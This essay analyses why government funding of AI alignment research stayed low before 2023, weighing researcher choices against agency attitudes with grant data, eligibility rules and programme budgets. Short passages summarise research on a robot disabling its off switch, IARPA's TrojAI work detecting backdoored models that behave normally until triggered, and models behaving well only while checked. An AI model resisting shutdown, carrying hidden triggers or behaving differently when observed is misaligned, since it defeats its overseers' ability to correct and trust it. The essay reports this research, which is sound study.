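# Did AI safety researchers' own choices keep government funding of alignment low before 2023?

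## Two explanations for the low government funding

AI alignment research is work meant to make AI systems, especially future, highly capable ones, pursue what their designers and users intend. It is part of AI safety research, which also covers other efforts to prevent serious harm from AI. In the decade before 2023, both grew from a handful of people into a small profession. Private donors and companies paid for nearly all of the work, and government science agencies paid for very little. In the United States, the most important of these agencies are the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main civilian funder of academic computer science, and DARPA, the Department of Defense's research agency, which has funded AI since the 1960s.

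The supply-side explanation is that funding was low because researchers sent the agencies few proposals and did not press them for a programme. The agency-side explanation is that the agencies did not want to fund the work or could not. People easily confuse the two because both predict few government awards.

### Who paid, 2014 to 2022

Sebastian Farquhar made the earliest careful count in AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017). He added up the budgets of organisations that worked explicitly on reducing the risk that AI far more capable than people destroys humanity or its prospects. In 2014 nearly all of this work took place at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in California. By 2016 more than 50 organisations had a programme on it, but universities still did little of the technical research.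 Farquhar estimated that they spent nothing on it in 2014 and 2015 and about $1.2m in 2016. Most of that money came through the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that ran the first open grant competition for AI safety in 2015.

His totals are estimates, and the company figures are especially rough because he guessed how much time individual researchers gave to safety and assumed each full-time researcher cost $300,000 a year. He also left out anyone who worked on verification, auditing or transparency for other reasons. Government agencies do fund such work, usually under the label of trustworthy AI, which covers robustness, interpretability, fairness and privacy. A count that starts with organisations devoted to superintelligence will show mostly private money, partly because that starting point tends to exclude this government-funded work.

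The best figures for later years come from donors' grant lists. Stephen McAleese compiled them in *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, which he updated in January 2025, and found that funding rose by an average of about $13m a year. The largest donor was Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, a foundation funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, a forum compilation from 2026, lists the foundation's yearly totals for technical safety. These vary widely because the foundation often makes one large grant to cover several years. A single $30m grant to OpenAI accounts for most of the 2017 total.

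| Year | Estimate | What the figure counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $1.75m | Spending by safety organisations and company teams | AI Impacts |
| 2015 | $3.3m | The same | AI Impacts |
| 2016 | $6.6m | The same | AI Impacts |
| 2017 | $43.2m | Open Philanthropy's grants only | *A Genealogy of AI Safety* |
| 2019 | about $40m | Spending within effective altruism, a movement of donors and researchers (80,000 Hours' estimate) | McAleese |
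| 2020 | $10m to $50m | Spending to reduce AI risk (the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate) | McAleese |
| 2021 | $81.7m | Open Philanthropy's grants only | *A Genealogy of AI Safety* |
| 2022 | about $32m | Grants from the FTX Future Fund only, February to August | McAleese |

The rows for 2014 to 2016 show what organisations spent, while those for 2017, 2021 and 2022 show what a single donor allocated, so they do not form one series. The 2022 figure may also be too high, because the Future Fund's parent company went bankrupt that November and some grantees may never have received their money.

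McAleese estimated that companies also spent about $32m a year on the safety teams at DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Conjecture, with a range of $19m to $54m. He multiplied guessed team sizes by salaries and doubled the result for overheads. The headcounts date from around 2023, so the figure for most earlier years would be lower. The nearest he comes to estimating public money is his figure for academic research that effective altruist donors did not pay for. His best guess was about $1m a year, with a range of $220,000 to $64m. The low end counts only academics with ties to effective altruism and the high end includes others whose work is relevant, so most of the spread comes from who is counted.

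Private funding has grown a great deal since then. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* puts Coefficient Giving's AI safety grants at about $400m in 2025 and projects $1bn for 2026. Governments have also become substantial funders, but only since 2023.

### How a public research grant works

For a public research grant, an agency issues a call, an institution submits a proposal, other experts review it, and the agency makes an award. NSF's procedure illustrates this pattern, and its outline stayed stable over the period. *Merit Review*, an NSF web page archived in late 2016, describes the same three phases (preparation, review and award processing) as the agency's current guidance.

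A funding call can be broad or narrow. NSF (2021), in the proposal guide that took effect that October, distinguishes programme descriptions and announcements, which invite work across a wide area, from solicitations, which are more focused, usually run for a limited time and have proposals compete directly. An award from a broad programme, such as machine learning or robotics, is a general grant, and it may pay for safety work even if nobody at the agency had safety in mind. A dedicated programme is a funding call whose stated subject is AI safety, and NSF had none before 2023.

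A scientist normally writes the proposal, but their employer submits it. The principal investigator, usually a faculty member, leads the project and is responsible for it. NSF accepts proposals from universities on behalf of their faculty, from non-profit research organisations and, on narrower terms, from companies. It discourages graduate students from submitting research proposals and, unless a particular call makes an exception, does not directly support individuals without an institution. The institution also needs a federal registration, which NSF recommends arranging at least 90 days ahead.

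Next a programme officer, who is a scientist, engineer or educator at the agency, usually sends the proposal to at least three outside experts. They judge its intellectual merit and its broader impacts, meaning its possible contribution to knowledge and to society. NSF tells applicants that a proposal can be funded without top marks from every reviewer, and that top marks don't guarantee funding, because the officer also weighs the balance of the portfolio, including whether an award would build capacity in a new and promising area. An officer's sympathy for alignment research, or lack of it, could therefore have led them to back a project that reviewers found odd or pass over one they liked.

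If the officer recommends an award and the division director agrees, a separate office makes the grant to the institution. NSF tries to tell applicants the outcome within six months. Principal investigators submit 2.3 proposals on average for every award they receive.

### The supply-side explanation

Stated in full, the supply-side explanation has four premises:

1. Few alignment researchers could apply, because few held a post from which they could lead a public grant.
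2. Those who could apply had easier money. Private donors met their needs with less trouble, so they did not go to an agency. This is a claim of crowding out, where one source of money leads people to stop seeking another.
3. Some researchers did not want government involved in the field, whether as a source of money or as an interested party.
4. Agencies would have paid had researchers asked.

Safety researchers themselves voiced versions of this view, often as advice. The forum post *AI Safety orgs should apply for government grants* invited people eligible for funding from the NSF or Horizon, the European Union's research programme, to join a group that would help its members apply. Another post, *Action*, asked readers to coordinate their answers to an NSF request for information. One commenter replied that NSF applications took long to write, evaluation took more than six months, success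 was uncertain, and good safety researchers might well prefer dedicated private funding anyway. This is premise 2, stated by someone who thought the preference reasonable.

Premises 1 to 3 (few researchers could apply, the eligible ones had easier sources of money, and some distrusted government) establish, at most, that agencies received few alignment proposals. To conclude that this kept government funding low, one also needs premise 4, that agencies would have funded more proposals if researchers had sent them. If 50 more had arrived and the agencies had declined them all, funding would have been the same, and the shortage of proposals would not explain why it was low.

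Premise 4 does not have to hold for every proposal or every agency, because a success rate near that of ordinary computer science proposals would be enough. The sums involved were also small for NSF. McAleese puts its computer science budget at about $1bn a year, and one per cent of that is more than the total Farquhar counted for 2016.

However, the effect of more applications would have depended on what the agencies were willing to fund. They might have funded alignment research as researchers conceived it, or only a related project, after the applicant had rewritten the proposal around robustness or verification. *AI Safety orgs should apply for government grants* lists this as a possible failure mode: applicants could win money for work that isn't relevant to safety and then have to do it. If only rewritten proposals could win, more applications would have raised government spending on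 work labelled safety but left alignment research with about as little public money as before. A researcher who foresaw that and did not apply was responding to the agencies' preferences as much as to her own.

### The agency-side explanation

The agency-side explanation starts from the absence of a dedicated alignment programme at NSF before 2023. This is weak evidence by itself, since general grants were open to any subject within their scope. The explanation also requires that reviewers and programme officers would have marked down alignment proposals to general programmes as too speculative or out of scope. The agencies may have lacked interest, or they may have had no budget to spare or no reviewers who knew the subject. The work they funded under neighbouring labels is evidence about their interest, because an agency that pays for research on robustness has shown some interest in making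 AI dependable.

Supporters of this explanation must also assume, though they usually don't say so, that enough qualified researchers would have applied if the agencies had offered money. If few had applied, even a willing agency would have spent almost nothing, and agency attitudes would have made no difference to the total. FLI's 2015 competition is relevant here because it invited academics to apply for private money.

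The two explanations can also interact, since researchers may have applied less because they expected to be rejected. If they were right about the agencies, the shortage of proposals resulted from agency attitudes, and it would be odd to blame the researchers for it. If the agencies would in fact have considered their proposals fairly, the mistake was the researchers' own, which supports the supply-side explanation. The number of applications would be the same in both cases. The outcomes of the proposals that researchers did submit would be much better evidence, but they are hard to find. NSF publishes its awards, but the reviews of a declined proposal go to its principal investigator and are seldom shared further.

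### Choice and constraint

Even if government funding stayed low because researchers submitted few proposals, their own choices may not have been the reason. A professor who could apply to NSF but takes a private grant instead has made a choice, but a doctoral student whom NSF discourages from applying has not, at least not in any sense that matters for the size of the government's budget.

Many cases fall between these. Farquhar noted that by early 2017 several key researchers had left non-profits and academic institutions for Google DeepMind and OpenAI. They moved voluntarily, and a researcher who leaves a university for a company gives up the usual route to a public grant. But few people change jobs with NSF's eligibility rules in mind, so the loss of eligibility was a side effect. Similarly, a founder who sets up a laboratory outside any university chooses an arrangement that later employees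 did not. Such a laboratory may still be eligible, since NSF's rules admit non-profit research laboratories in the United States. If its director never registers it or looks for a suitable call, the staff cannot apply because of a decision that someone at the laboratory could have made differently.

Premise 1, that few alignment researchers could apply, therefore reflects both choices and constraints, and counting eligible posts won't show how much of each. Premises 2 and 3, about easier money and distrust of government, more clearly describe choices. Even if the supply-side explanation is entirely right, researchers' own choices may be only partly responsible for the low funding.

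### A worked example

Some invented numbers show how the pieces fit together. Take 100 alignment researchers. Suppose 30% of them hold a post from which they can apply, 20% of those apply, and 20% of the applicants win a grant of $500,000 each. The total is

100 × 0.30 × 0.20 × 0.20 × $500,000 = $600,000.

That gives 30 eligible people, 6 applicants and 1.2 awards. The table varies the rates and keeps everything else fixed. All its numbers are invented.

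| Case | Eligible | Apply | Win | Awards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 30% | 20% | 20% | 1.2 | $600,000 |
| Every eligible researcher applies | 30% | 100% | 20% | 6 | $3m |
| Agencies fund every proposal | 30% | 20% | 100% | 6 | $3m |
| Everyone is eligible | 100% | 20% | 20% | 4 | $2m |
| All eligible apply and all win | 30% | 100% | 100% | 30 | $15m |
| All eligible apply, agencies fund 1% | 30% | 100% | 1% | 0.3 | $150,000 |

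If every eligible researcher applies and the success rate stays at 20%, the total rises fivefold, to $3m, as the supply-side explanation implies. In the last row, every eligible researcher applies but the agencies fund only one proposal in a hundred, and the total is a quarter of its starting value. Because the factors are multiplied together, a value near zero for any one of them keeps funding low whatever the other values are.

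Because the two factors multiply, there is also no unique way to divide the blame. Going from the starting point to the case where all eligible researchers apply and all win adds $14.4m. If the researchers change first, their change adds $2.4m and the agencies' change then adds $12m. If the agencies change first, the two amounts are reversed. Counting in ratios avoids the problem of order, since each change multiplies the total by five, but the division then depends on the benchmark. No agency funds every proposal, and against a normal success rate of, say, 25%, the agencies in the example fall only slightly short, so most of the shortfall moves to the researchers. A figure such as "70% responsible" for the researchers would therefore depend more on the choice of benchmark than on the history.

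The example oversimplifies the real case by treating the rates as independent. The 24 eligible people who did not apply may have had weaker proposals than the six who did. If they won at half the rate, universal application would bring in $1.8m instead of $3m. Or the rates might rise together. NSF looks for reviewers who are experts in a proposal's field, so a field whose members start to apply and win may supply more of the reviewers after some years.

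### Asking for a programme

Researchers can also seek funding without applying for a grant, by pressing an agency to create a dedicated programme. They can do this by answering its requests for information, commenting on its research plans, or talking to its programme officers. *Action* was one such attempt to make AI safety one of the areas NSF funds, regardless of who received the grants.

Success here could change every factor in the multiplication. NSF's rules allow a solicitation to add its own review criteria and to depart from the standard list of who may apply. More researchers would have a reason to apply, and reviewers would no longer have to wonder whether safety belonged in the programme. The sums are also much larger. When NSF did open a safety programme, for 2023 and 2024, McAleese put it at $20m, of which Open Philanthropy supplied $5m. At the example's invented award size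 of $500,000, that would fund 40 grants, more than its 30 eligible researchers could take up at one each. A programme on that scale has to draw in people from outside the existing field. The doubtful commenter on *Action* feared that the money would therefore go largely to academics in related areas who could recast their research as safety.

Premise 1, that few alignment researchers could apply for grants, is a much weaker excuse here, because a doctoral student or an independent researcher who could never serve as principal investigator can still answer a request for information. When such people knew of an opening and let it pass, that was fully their choice. Premise 4 must now be that an agency would have created a programme if researchers had pressed for one. This is harder to show than a fair success rate for individual proposals, because the decision is a single yes or no. Agency staff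 can also write a solicitation without being asked, so the absence of a safety programme before 2023 reflects their decisions as well as the researchers' silence.

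## How much government money reached safety research before 2023

Whether government funding was low depends heavily on what counts as safety research. NSF did not publish a breakdown of its AI grants by aim, so outsiders had to estimate how much went to safety. The most detailed attempt is *Trust Issues*, by the Federation of American Scientists, a Washington policy organisation. It covers grants from NSF's computer science directorate, the agency's main funder of AI, for fiscal years 2018 to 2022.

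### What NSF's computer science grants paid for

The analysts searched NSF's public award database for terms such as "machine learning", "computer vision" and "reinforcement learning". They chose broad terms so they would miss few AI grants. The search returned about 1,000 awards a year, many of which had little to do with AI. The analysts read the titles and abstracts of 100 randomly chosen awards from each year, set aside those that were not about AI, and sorted the rest by main aim. They counted four aims as trustworthy AI: interpretability, robustness and safety, fairness, and privacy. They labeled the other AI grants "capabilities" if the work made AI systems better at some task, or "applications" if it used existing methods in another field.

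By this method, trustworthy AI received roughly 10% to 15% of the directorate's AI money each year, with no trend. Robustness and safety together received about 6%, and interpretability and fairness about 2% each. Privacy grew from under 1% in 2018 to over 6% in 2022, although the study's summary gives 0.1% and about 5%. Including grants with trustworthiness as a second or third aim brings the total share over the five years to about 18%.

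These results do not fit together perfectly. If privacy gained five points or more while the total stayed flat, the other three aims together must have lost about as much, yet the analysts saw no trend in them. Small samples easily produce this kind of inconsistency, and these samples were smaller than they look.

The percentages are shares of the AI grants left in each year's 100 after the analysts removed the other grants. GovCIO Media & Research's *NSF Funded 500 New AI Programs in 2023 With More to Come* reports about 500 new AI projects across the NSF in fiscal 2023, which allows a rough guess at how many were left. If about 500 of each year's 1,000 search results were AI grants, about 50 of each 100 would have remained. The table uses that guess to show how many grants each percentage represents, with 95% confidence intervals for samples of that size.

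| Share | Grants in one year (of 50) | Range for one year | Grants in five years (of 250) | Range for five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12% (all trustworthy AI) | 6 | 5% to 24% | 30 | 8% to 17% |
| 6% (robustness and safety) | 3 | 1% to 17% | 15 | 3% to 10% |
| 2% (interpretability or fairness) | 1 | under 1% to 11% | 5 | 1% to 5% |

The true uncertainty is even larger, because the shares are measured in money and one large award can outweigh several small ones. The analysts also made many judgement calls, working from abstracts that may not mention all of a project's aims, and they asked readers to treat the results cautiously.

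The five-year averages are still good enough here. Trustworthy AI received roughly a tenth of NSF's AI money, and the true figure is very unlikely to have been 1% or 40%. The year-to-year comparisons are much weaker. The growth in privacy may amount to one small grant in 2018 and about three ordinary ones in 2022. NSF's priorities may also have changed even though the total shows no trend, because a real rise from 10% to 15% would be hard to detect in samples with five to eight relevant grants.

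### From percentages to dollars

The Federation of American Scientists put NSF's spending on AI research at nearly $800m a year. The 10 to 15% for trustworthy AI would then be $80m to $120m, and the 6% for robustness and safety would be $48m. These are rough estimates, because the percentages describe one directorate, while the $800m seems to cover the whole agency. The $800m also matches the more than $800m that GovCIO Media & Research reported for fiscal 2023, so it probably describes the end of the period better than the beginning. If the budget were half as large, trustworthy AI would have received $40m to $60m a year and robustness and safety $24m. Even $24m is more than half of what 80,000 Hours thought the effective altruism movement spent on AI safety in 2019.

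Very little of this money came from programmes whose stated subject was trustworthiness. The Federation's analysts estimated that these programmes spent around $20m a year, or 2.5% of the $800m. The analysts' examples are a programme on fairness in AI, a research institute for trustworthy AI, and NSF's safety programme of 2023, so spending in most earlier years was presumably lower. If trustworthy AI received at least $40m in total, at least half of that must have come through general grants.

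NSF supported a good deal of research in neighbouring subjects without a dedicated programme for them. The lack of an alignment programme suggests that nobody senior had made alignment a priority, but it is weak evidence of what reviewers were willing to fund.

The amount spent on robustness doesn't measure how much went to alignment. The analysts used the robustness category for work that makes AI systems more reliable in unfamiliar conditions or against inputs designed to fool them. Their example is a project that gets a vision model to learn dependable patterns instead of coincidences in its training data. Alignment researchers have good reason to want such work, but it doesn't address their central problem, because a system can reliably pursue a goal that nobody wanted it to have. Some alignment work may also fall outside the trustworthy categories. The analysts could easily have classified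 a grant to teach robots what people want as "capabilities", because a robot that understands its user is better at its task.

Other studies face the same difficulty. *Who Cares About Trust* (Toney and Probasco, 2023), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes trustworthy AI as a shifting concept with many parts. Most papers deal with it only partly or in one application, so anyone counting them has to decide which to include.

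### How the counting produces part of the gap

Farquhar's totals for AI Impacts instead leave out mainstream work on verification and control, because its relevance is hard to judge and its budgets are hard to find. He also wanted to show the AI safety community how it was setting its own priorities, and the exclusion makes sense for that purpose.

However, the totals are a poor measure of what governments paid for. Suppose a professor holds an NSF grant to prove that a neural network will never steer a vehicle off the road. The whole grant belongs in the Federation's robustness category, but it belongs in Farquhar's total only if the professor thinks of herself as working on superintelligence.

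If only a tenth of NSF's robustness money counted as relevant to advanced AI, that would be $2.4m to $4.8m a year on the estimates above. Farquhar's total for the entire field in 2016 was $6.6m. The years differ, so this only shows the scale, but even a fairly strict classification of NSF's existing awards could considerably change the apparent balance between public and private money.

### Public money behind alignment papers

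A more direct check is to see who paid for papers that clearly belong to alignment research. Much of the academic work in this period built on *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) at the University of California, Berkeley. The paper formally defined the value alignment problem as a game between a human and a robot. Both receive rewards according to the human's preferences, but the robot does not know those preferences at the start. The human therefore has a reason to teach, and the robot has a reason to learn instead of just copying what the human does.

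*The Off-Switch Game* (2016) covers a related problem, in which a human can switch a robot off but the robot can disable the switch. A robot that takes its objective for granted has an incentive to disable the switch unless the human is perfectly rational. If the robot is uncertain about its objective and treats the human's decision as evidence about it, it can have a reason to leave the switch alone.

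Four later papers in this line of work acknowledge public funding:

- *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) proposes that a robot should treat the reward function its designer wrote as evidence of what the designer wanted, and not as the last word. Its funders were the Air Force Office of Scientific Research and NSF, through a graduate fellowship, alongside Open Philanthropy, FLI and Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI.
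- *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) gives a faster way to solve the game between human and robot. NSF's National Robotics Initiative and Open Philanthropy supported it.
- *Value Alignment Verification* (2020) concerns how to test whether a robot's values match a person's. It came from a laboratory at the University of Texas at Austin and another at Berkeley. The Texas group lists four NSF grants and money from the research offices of the Navy, Air Force and Army. The Berkeley group lists an NSF robotics grant, the Air Force and a Navy award for young investigators. The acknowledgement names no private donor.
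- *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the off-switch result to any beliefs the robot might hold and any pattern of human error, and proves that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. The work grew out of a MIRIx workshop, one of a series of local meetings that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute sponsored, and a grant from the Australian Research Council paid for part of it.

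Governments therefore did pay for some alignment research. Even an off-switch paper that began at a workshop connected with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, about as far from the mainstream as the field went, had some government funding. The American military money came from the services' own research offices, and DARPA funded none of the four papers.

Some awards are better evidence of an agency's attitude than others. NSF gives graduate fellowships to students it considers promising, who can then work on almost anything. The fellowship behind *Inverse Reward Design* therefore shows that public money reached alignment research, but not that a reviewer ever judged an alignment proposal. It also shows that doctoral students could get NSF money, even though the agency discouraged them from submitting research proposals.

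The robotics grants are better evidence, because reviewers had to approve a project. But a proposal about how robots learn from people could win funding for its value to robotics, and an acknowledgement does not show whether the proposal used the word "alignment". These laboratories may well have won money for robotics and done alignment research on the side. Even so, general grants supported alignment research when its methods overlapped with an established subject. Researchers whose ideas lacked that overlap, such as those working on the logical foundations of reasoning in very capable agents, had less to offer a robotics panel.

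Four well-known papers cannot establish what share of alignment research had public support. Their acknowledgements also do not show how much each funder gave, so a $500,000 grant looks the same as a summer's stipend. All four papers come from people with some connection to a university, so they give no information about researchers at non-profits and companies. Two of the Berkeley papers list both public and private funders, which shows that the same work could receive both kinds of money.

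### Defence and intelligence programmes

American defence and intelligence agencies ran larger programmes on closely related problems. At DARPA, unlike in NSF's general programmes, a programme manager usually defines a problem and teams compete to work on it, so a researcher with her own agenda has to fit it to the agency's.

The programme with the name closest to AI safety was Assured Autonomy, which DARPA announced in August 2017 (DARPA, 2017). It concerned machines that learn, such as driverless vehicles and drones. According to DARPA's *Assured Autonomy*, the usual safety standards assume that a person stays in control and that a system stops changing once it enters service. The programme aimed instead at "continual assurance", in which engineers would make a provisional case at the design stage that a system was safe and worked correctly, then monitor and update that case while the system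 was in use. The Pentagon's testing office still listed the programme in May 2022, in DOT&E's *Assured Autonomy* (2022). SRI, a Californian research institute that took part, put its own share at $2.02m in *DARPA Assured Autonomy*.

Two other DARPA programmes funded related work. Explainable AI funded work on machine learning systems that could explain their conclusions in terms a military user would understand. Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD), which began in 2019, funded work on defences against inputs altered to fool a model. University researchers could take part, and UMIACS's *DARPA Awards $3.1M for ML Researchers to Counter Rising Threat of Attacks* describes an award to a team at the University of Maryland.

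DARPA's March 2019 budget documents give yearly figures for Assured Autonomy and Explainable AI (DARPA, 2019) and for GARD (DARPA, *RDT&E Budget Item Justification*, 2019). The 2020 amounts are requests to Congress.

| Programme | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 (requested) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assured Autonomy | $15.7m | $17.5m | $25.6m |
| Explainable AI | $17.4m | $18.8m | $26.1m |
| GARD | none | $6.1m | $17.2m |
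| Together | about $33m | about $42m | about $69m |

In 2018 Assured Autonomy and Explainable AI took nearly half of DARPA's $69m budget line for applied research on AI and human-machine partnership. In 2019 the three programmes together cost about as much as 80,000 Hours estimated the effective altruism movement spent on AI safety that year.

DARPA's interest was narrower than that of alignment researchers, though. It wanted machines that commanders could trust enough to use, and the budget document justifies Assured Autonomy partly as a way to deploy them faster. The programme's methods check a system against safety properties that engineers have already written down. Much alignment research starts from the worry that people cannot write down what they want accurately enough, and that a very capable system will exploit the gap between what they wrote and what they meant. An alignment researcher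 might have won money from Assured Autonomy, but probably by working on the easier part of the problem, checking whether a system meets a written specification.

The wording of such documents is a poor guide here too. Under a different programme, on human-machine symbiosis, DARPA planned to create "human-aligned agent technologies" in 2019, which were assistants that would learn to help individual operators with planning tasks. A search for "aligned" would find them but could easily miss a robotics grant that funded an alignment paper.

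The programme closest to alignment in substance may have been TrojAI, which studied hidden backdoors in AI models. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), the research agency of the American intelligence services, ran it. An attacker who tampers with a model's training can make it behave normally in every test but misbehave when a particular trigger appears. Alignment researchers worry that, even without an attacker, a model could learn in training to behave well only while people are checking it.

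IARPA held a meeting for possible applicants on 26 February 2019, issued its call for proposals on 2 May and accepted them until 25 July, 12 weeks later. Work began in 2020, according to the programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026). The first aim was to detect backdoors in finished models. A second phase, from 2022, covered more kinds of AI and added the task of removing backdoors without damaging the model. Researchers from Purdue, Indiana University, Boston University and several other universities took part.

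The teams developed two main detection methods. One looks for statistical oddities in a model's internal parameters, which is fast but works poorly on large models. The other works backwards from the model's behaviour to find the trigger, which takes far more computation but did better as models grew. Reese and colleagues also report that models can develop similar weaknesses by accident when they learn misleading shortcuts from their data, and that some of the programme's methods help find these flaws. Completely removing a backdoor remained unsolved.

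This was useful safety research by almost any standard, and alignment researchers could reasonably have applied to do it. But the programme began working on large language models only after Meta released its LLaMA models in February 2023. Before then, its teams studied image classifiers, smaller language models and other systems much less capable than the ones that most worried alignment researchers.

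### Three ways to define the gap

Under the broadest definition, trustworthy AI, there is little shortfall in government funding to explain. NSF and DARPA together probably spent more on it than private donors spent on AI safety in most of these years. The Federation's analysts argued that the share should have been higher and urged NSF to expand its focused programmes, but their disagreement was over priorities within a substantial budget.

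The narrowest definition counts only people and organisations that set out to prevent catastrophe from very capable AI. By this definition, public funding was close to nothing, partly because of whom it leaves out. It also makes the supply-side explanation look slightly stronger, since a small group that mostly worked outside universities was bound to send agencies few proposals.

The fairest test counts as alignment any research on making AI systems pursue what people intend, whoever does it and whatever the grant was for. Public money did reach this work, but nobody has added it up, and even the Federation's study could easily have missed it. One per cent of NSF's AI money would have been $4m to $8m a year, about as much as Farquhar counted for the whole field in 2016. If such research had received that share, a sample of about 250 AI grants would be expected to include two or three such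 projects, and might include none. The claim that funding was low on this definition therefore rests mostly on the absence of a programme and the field's reliance on donors, not on a count of grants.

| Definition | What it includes | Government money before 2023 | How low was it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow: the AI safety community | Work by people and organisations that explicitly aim to reduce the risk from very capable AI | Close to nothing, with no dedicated programme at NSF | Extremely low, partly because of how the definition works |
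| Middle: the alignment problem | Research on making AI systems pursue what people intend, whoever does it | Some, through robotics grants, military research offices, student fellowships and at least one Australian grant; no total exists | Probably low, but not zero |
| Broad: trustworthy AI | Robustness, interpretability, fairness and privacy | Perhaps $40m to $120m a year at NSF, plus about $42m in 2019 for three DARPA programmes | Not low beside private spending on AI safety, though a modest share of public spending on AI |

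## How many alignment researchers could apply for government grants

NSF normally gives research grants to organisations, so whether alignment researchers could apply depended first on who employed them. The first premise of the supply-side explanation is that few had qualifying jobs. This is mostly true of people who described themselves as working on AI safety, but it is less clear that only they should be counted.

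### NSF's rules on who may submit

NSF's 2021 guide allows universities and non-profit laboratories to submit proposals only if they are in the United States. A non-profit doesn't need a university partner. NSF may fund a company's unsolicited proposal if the project is of special national concern, has special resources available for it, or is especially good. NSF rarely funds foreign organisations directly.

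The guide excludes most people without an institution because recipients of federal money must show that they can follow federal rules on accounting and audits. NSF advises the people it excludes to join an organisation that meets this requirement.

This rule used to be looser. In 2001 NSF told unaffiliated scientists in the United States that they might be eligible, and under the guide NSF used from January 2013, an unaffiliated principal investigator could still ask NSF to reconsider a declined proposal. Independent researchers may therefore have been able to apply in limited cases during the field's early years.

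| Researcher | Position under NSF's 2021 guide |
|---|---|
| Professor at an American university | Could lead a proposal, which the university submitted |
| Doctoral student | Could work as an assistant on a professor's grant; in some divisions a professor could submit a dissertation proposal for them |
| Employee of an American non-profit laboratory, such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) | Could apply through the non-profit |
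| Employee of an American company | Could apply through the company, on narrower terms |
| Independent researcher living on a small private grant | Could not normally apply without joining an organisation |
| Researcher at a foreign institution | Could rarely receive NSF money directly |

A dedicated programme might not have made more researchers eligible. NSF's first safety programme, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), accepted proposals only from universities and non-profits, which excluded companies.

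Britain and the European Union had different rules but favoured much the same people, so a freelance researcher there had little better access to grants than one in the United States. British research councils took proposals from universities, their own institutes and independent research organisations they had already approved, so a new non-profit needed approval before it could apply. The European Research Council funds individual scientists of any nationality, but an institution in the EU or an associated country has to host them. Much other EU research money went to consortia with partners in several countries.

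### Headcounts by employer

Farquhar, writing for AI Impacts, divides the work of 2014 about evenly between MIRI's technical research and studies of humanity's long-term prospects at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Only a little of the Oxford work was technical. If each employee cost $100,000 with overheads, the $1.75m spent that year would have paid for 17 or 18 people, including managers and philosophers. Perhaps five to ten of them were technical researchers.

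By Farquhar's count, MIRI had seven research fellows at the end of 2016 and was still the only non-profit doing technical research. He put Google DeepMind at the equivalent of three or four full-time safety researchers, and OpenAI and Google Brain at about one each. University researchers are harder to count, but the $1.2m he thought universities spent on technical work that year would pay for 8 to 20 people at $60,000 to $150,000 each.

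McAleese counted about 300 full-time technical researchers in 2022 and 100 more people doing non-technical work, as he recalls in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025). He got the technical figure by listing organisations and estimating the staff of each, so the researchers can be sorted by type of employer. The ranges below are the sums of his low and high estimates for each organisation, so they probably overstate the uncertainty somewhat.

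| Employer | 2014 | End of 2016 | 2022 | Range for 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universities | A few, at Oxford | 8 to 20 | 68 | 26 to 133 |
| Non-profits | Fewer than 10, at MIRI | 7, at MIRI | 48 | 30 to 80 |
| Companies | Almost none | 4 to 7 | 81 | 28 to 195 |
| Independent researchers, trainees and others | No estimate | No estimate | 80 | 15 to 150 |
| Total | 5 to 10 | 20 to 35 | 277 | 99 to 558 |

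Many of these researchers worked outside the United States. In 2022, about 49 were at American universities and 44 at American non-profits, so a third of the total worked for employers whose proposals NSF would ordinarily accept. If American companies are included, the share is nearly half.

Far fewer people could have led a project, because most of those at universities were students and junior researchers. McAleese's list includes five American university groups. If each had one to three faculty members, and each of the five American non-profits had one or two people senior enough to be credible principal investigators, the total is 10 to 25 people. That is 4% to 9% of the field, well below the 30% in the worked example.

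NSF receives over 50,000 proposals a year and funds about 11,000, a success rate of 22%, according to its *Prospective New Awardee Guide* (2018). If all 10 to 25 eligible people had submitted one proposal each and succeeded at that rate, they would have won two to six awards. At the example's $500,000 per award, that is $1.1m to $2.8m for a year's proposals, when private donors and companies were spending tens of millions. The total could have been higher, since a few people might have submitted several proposals or won a large grant for a research centre. But the estimate suggests that government would have remained a minor funder of the self-described field in 2022 even if every eligible person had applied and reviewers had treated their proposals like any others. In 2014 the equivalent figure would have been close to zero.

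### What stood in a non-profit's way

A non-profit that was eligible under NSF's rules also had to pass a review of its finances. NSF treats any organisation without an active award in the past five years as new, and gives it 15 days from the request to supply 14 items. These include a chart of accounts, written policies on allowable spending, a sample of staff time records and financial statements for the past two years. An organisation without audited statements can send unaudited ones with its tax returns.

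Overheads would not have stopped anyone from applying. Universities negotiate a rate with the government, which takes a lot of paperwork, but an organisation that had never had a negotiated rate could charge 10% of most direct costs without further documents. The 10% rate is a poor deal for a laboratory with high rent.

The requirement for two years of accounts probably mattered more by the end of the period, because 38 of the 48 non-profit researchers in the 2022 count worked at organisations founded in 2021 or 2022. For the years before 2021, whether technical safety non-profits could have applied to NSF depends largely on whether MIRI could have.

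MIRI, called the Singularity Institute until 2013, at least considered grants. The Singularity Institute's *Strategic Plan* (2011) has a line about applying for them, especially from funders of work on the safety of synthetic biology and nanotechnology, but does not mention any government agency. The plan also includes publishing audited accounts and arranging credit to cover payroll during recurring cash shortages, which suggests that MIRI would have found a federal award hard to administer. MIRI spent around $500,000 a year, according to notes from Open Philanthropy (2011).

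There is no known application from MIRI to a government agency. This is only weak evidence that MIRI never applied, because NSF does not publish the proposals it declines.

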